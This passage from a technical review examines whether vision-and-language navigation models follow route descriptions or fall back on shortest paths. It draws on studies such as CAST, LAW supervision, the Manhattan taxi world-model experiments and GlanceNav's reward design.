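These figures come from adding up the trial counts that Glossop and colleagues list for each instruction, which gives 68 successes in 135 trials for the CAST model and 23 for the standard one. This gap is wider than the one in their text, which reports an average of 53% and an improvement of 27%. The smaller network also did better than the larger standard model, which suggests that the added data mattered more than network size.

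The instructions closest to a choice of route are the six that told the robot to move to the left or right of a chair, a pole or a pillar. The two models did almost equally well on these, with 13 successes in 30 trials for the CAST model and 12 for the standard one. The CAST model succeeded in 11 of the 20 chair and pole trials, against 2 for the standard model, but the standard model succeeded in all ten pillar trials, five on each side, against 2 for the CAST model. A model that ignored its instruction could hardly pass the pillar on the correct side in all ten trials, so the standard model must have used the instruction in at least that scene.

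Glossop and colleagues describe the standard model as largely ignoring language and falling back on generic driving. They counted only successes, not how often each model did what it would have done without the instruction, so their results give a follow rate but no default rate, unlike those from LIBERO-CF. The added labels were also imperfect. Eleven people judged 20 ordinary and 20 counterfactual labels and accepted roughly 60% to 70% of them, though they could also reject a label if its path would have led to a collision.

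### Guiding a strayed agent back to the described route

CAST adds instructions and movements, while *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* keeps the instructions and buildings the same and changes only what counts as the correct next move. This makes it a cleaner but narrower test of the training signal.

Suppose the instruction describes the hall route, but the agent strays into the dining room during training. The usual expert computes the shortest path from there to the library. That path runs along the gallery, so the agent learns to walk through the gallery when the instruction describes the hall. The LAW expert instead sends the agent back towards the nearest waypoint on the described route, which is the door outside the bedroom. The two experts agree as long as the agent stays on a reference route that is also the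 shortest path.

The researchers trained the same network with each expert. In unseen R2R-CE buildings, the results were:

| Expert heads for | Success | SPL | nDTW | SDTW | Waypoints visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 29% | 27 | 50 | 24 | 41% |
| The described route | 35% | 31 | 54 | 29 | 47% |

A waypoint counts as visited if the agent comes within half a metre of it. All the measures improved, even SPL. Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW of the successful walks, which is about 83 for both agents. So when the agents succeeded, they kept about equally close to the described route, and most of the rise in nDTW came from succeeding more often. That is unsurprising, because few R2R-CE routes are clearly indirect. The training improved the agent's navigation, but these averages don't show that it made the agent follow instructions more closely.

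The larger advantage on the less direct routes is better evidence. The researchers also report improvements of 6 points in waypoints visited and 2 points in nDTW on the continuous version of RxR. Waypoint spacing made little difference. nDTW in unseen buildings stayed between 52 and 54 for spacings ranging from two waypoints per route to one every 25 centimetres. Mixing the two experts gave an nDTW of 53 at best.

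*Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) raises the related objection that correcting an agent from wherever it has ended up can conflict with what it has seen on the way. Its method returns the agent to a valid part of the route and corrects it there. The measured benefit is very small. Ordinary corrections raised success from 57.0% to 57.1%, and adding the new ones brought it to 57.2%.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

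Neither study varied only the shape of the training routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, though in a setting without route descriptions. They turned Manhattan taxi rides into sequences, each with a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. The networks never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links.

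The first of three training sets contained shortest paths, the second contained "noisy" shortest paths computed after randomly changing the lengths of the streets, and the third contained random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, the network trained on shortest paths produced the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Then they forced detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, with a fixed probability at each move. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid, meaning the rides used only real streets and ended at the destination.

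| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Rides in the shortest-path set average about 38 moves, so when 1% of moves are detours, about a third of rides contain at least one. About a third of rides also failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected rides fail. Even the network trained on random walks dropped to a 51% success rate when Vafa and colleagues forced it to take the turn it had assigned the lowest probability at 75% of moves.

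This experiment tests whether the network has learned the map, not whether it follows instructions. The network receives a destination but no route to follow, and the experimenters force it onto detours without warning. The result still matters for tests of instruction-following because it gives another reason why a model might fail on an alternative route. A model trained on shortest paths could correctly turn left towards the gallery, reach a place that was never on its training routes to a library, and fail to find the way from there. The map and the mask prevented this in Zang and colleagues' kitchen model.

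The three networks also differed in size and in how much data they were trained on. The random-walk set had 91 million sequences, compared with 31 million noisy shortest paths and 2.9 million shortest paths. The shortest-path network had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion. Size can't be the main explanation, since the large network trained on noisy shortest paths failed as badly as the small one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make a better comparison in *World Modeling in Transformers*, using a narrower network trained on random walks. Its dimensions imply about as many parameters as the shortest-path network has. It completed 77.5% of rides in the hardest detour test, compared with 0% for the shortest-path network, though the two still differed in the amount of training data.

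Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree, after examining the networks' internal activity. They tested how reliably they could read the taxi's position from it, and whether they could also recover which intersection each street leads to.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered | Rides completed with detours |
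|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

By this account, the random-walk network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. Artificially strengthening its record of the current intersection raised the share of completed rides from 63.1% to 71.9%. A failure after a detour therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a map.

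The networks trained on shortest paths had poor maps, but they had an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and changing this signal changed where they went. So this training seems to teach a network to head for the goal but not much about the streets in between. In the random-walk network, Beckmann and colleagues also found a single internal signal that shifted its routes between wandering and nearly shortest paths. By default, the network wandered, as its training routes did.

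### A preference for short paths without shortest-path data

Varied training routes may not be enough to remove a preference for the shortest path, because a model's default routes may not simply copy the routes it was trained on. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial graphs, where every link has one direction and no path returns to its start. For each training example, they picked a start and a goal, listed the possible paths between them and chose one at random. This method did not favour short paths, but the trained network's paths were still shorter on average than the real paths between the same points.

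To explain this, Khona and colleagues reduced the network to a single layer and worked out a simple procedure that imitates it. The procedure adds the goal's vector to the current point's vector, then moves to the point whose vector best matches the sum. On 500 new pairs, the procedure was right 99.8% of the time and the network 99.6%, and over 75% of their paths were identical. Points closer to the goal tended to have vectors more similar to the goal's, so the network favoured steps towards it.

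Like the taxi experiment, this one has no route descriptions, so it measures the model's default preference, not whether it follows instructions. The graphs are also tiny compared with a building full of images, and the taxi network trained on random walks did not show this preference. Still, the result means that a navigation model could prefer short routes for reasons unrelated to R2R's shortest paths. If so, retraining on indirect routes might weaken the preference without removing it.

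In a second experiment by Khona and colleagues, the task was closer to following a description. They joined several small graphs into a chain and gave the network example paths that showed which graph led to which. The network then had to reach a goal in the last graph by passing through the ones in between. It succeeded with new orders of graphs, but only for chains no longer than the longest in its training data. When the examples showed two different chains to the same goal, it mostly took the one shown first. A navigation model trained on varied but short routes could similarly follow short detours but fail on a long one.

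### Rewards that still favour the shortest path

Much navigation training in 2026 still pushes models to take the shortest path to the goal. *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that succeeds in 71.9% of R2R-CE episodes and 73.6% of RxR-CE episodes. The system first learns to imitate demonstrations, then learns from a shortest-path expert's corrections, and finally is trained with a reward. The reward is zero unless the model stops within the success radius, and otherwise depends only on how close to the goal it stops.

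In the practice stage, if the model drifts 1 metre further from the goal than its closest point so far, the system later returns it to that point. The expert then makes up to 16 small moves along the shortest path, and the model finishes the walk by itself. If this second attempt gets a higher reward than the original, training reinforces the expert's moves.

This could go wrong when the instruction is to go through the gallery. The door outside the bedroom is 8 metres from the library by the hall, and the west hall is 10 metres away, so a model that correctly turns left seems to drift after 1 metre. The system returns it to the door, and the expert sets off along the hall. If the original walk failed somewhere in the gallery and the second attempt reaches the library, the model learns to turn right when the instruction says left.

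Dao and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that on RxR-CE a branch "can start on a correct detour and teach a shortcut". They suggest this as a likely reason their method helped less there. Compared with ordinary practice for the same reward, the method added 5.1 points of success on R2R-CE but only 1.2 on RxR-CE. Path fidelity on RxR-CE did not fall, with an nDTW of 70.7 against 70.3, so any shortcuts the method taught were too few or too mild to lower the average. They also tried returning the model to its furthest point along the reference route, which gave 69.7% success on R2R-CE, compared with 71.9% for the goal-based version. Single runs of one set-up differ by about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that the goal-based version is better even on R2R-CE.

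Other rewards penalize detours outright. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, use

```
reward = closeness to the goal - 0.25 · max(L - L*, 0) / L*
```

where L is the length of the walk and L* the length of the shortest path. Closeness is 1 at the goal itself. In the example building, the hall route is 10 metres and the gallery route 14, so a model that stops exactly at the goal earns 1.0 by the hall and 0.9 by the gallery, whatever the instruction describes.

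The researchers also forced their model to take its least likely move for the first three steps, much as Vafa and colleagues did with the taxis. Its SPL fell by 10.0 points, compared with 22.2 points for the model they started from, so the reward taught it to recover efficiently. But a model that went back to the described route would have had a lower SPL.

A tester can't tell from ordinary R2R scores whether such rewards make a model rely less on its instruction, and so should run the same route pairs before and after the practice stage. If success on shortest routes rises and the follow rate on alternative routes falls, the reward has probably strengthened the model's tendency to take the shortest path regardless of its instruction. Scoring RxR's indirect routes separately would take less work and could substitute for this test.

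### Telling obedience from skill

An improvement after retraining doesn't prove that the old routes caused the shortcut. New data also bring more practice, more varied wording and unfamiliar positions, which can all make a model more competent. In the mixture model, the pass rate on alternative routes is L·c, where L is how often the navigation model uses its instruction and c is its competence, and either could have risen. Since c can't exceed 1, a model that uses its instruction half of the time can't pass more than 50% of alternative routes. Greater competence alone could therefore raise its pass rate from 40% to 50%, but a rise to 70% would mean it was using the instruction more often, if the mixture model's assumptions hold.

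Glossop and colleagues' experiments with a robot arm are a more direct check. They applied CAST to six table-top tasks, such as picking up a toy frog, and ran each task ten times with only the necessary objects present and ten times with extra objects added.

| Model | Necessary objects only | Other objects added |
|---|---|---|
| With CAST data | 35 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Standard | 32 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

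(The rows for individual tasks add up to 32, though the printed total is 35.) The two models were about equally capable when there were no other objects to pick up, so the 13-trial gap with other objects present probably reflects better use of the instruction. However, results on individual tasks vary widely. The CAST model put a mushroom in a pot in three of ten trials on a clear table and eight of ten on a crowded one. The navigation trials have no similar control for basic ability, and the standard model may just have had less practice at driving along walls.

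A clear rise in L would show only that the new data taught the model to use its instruction, which it might have learned from any large addition of varied text. To test whether the routes themselves were the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same buildings, with equal numbers of routes and with walks and descriptions of matching length. One copy would get only shortest paths. The other would get pairs of different routes between the same two points, so that the start and destination no longer determine the route. If both copies did equally well on shortest routes in new buildings, but the second followed many more of the alternative routes and took the default route less often, the link between destination and route in the training data would be the most likely cause of the shortcut.
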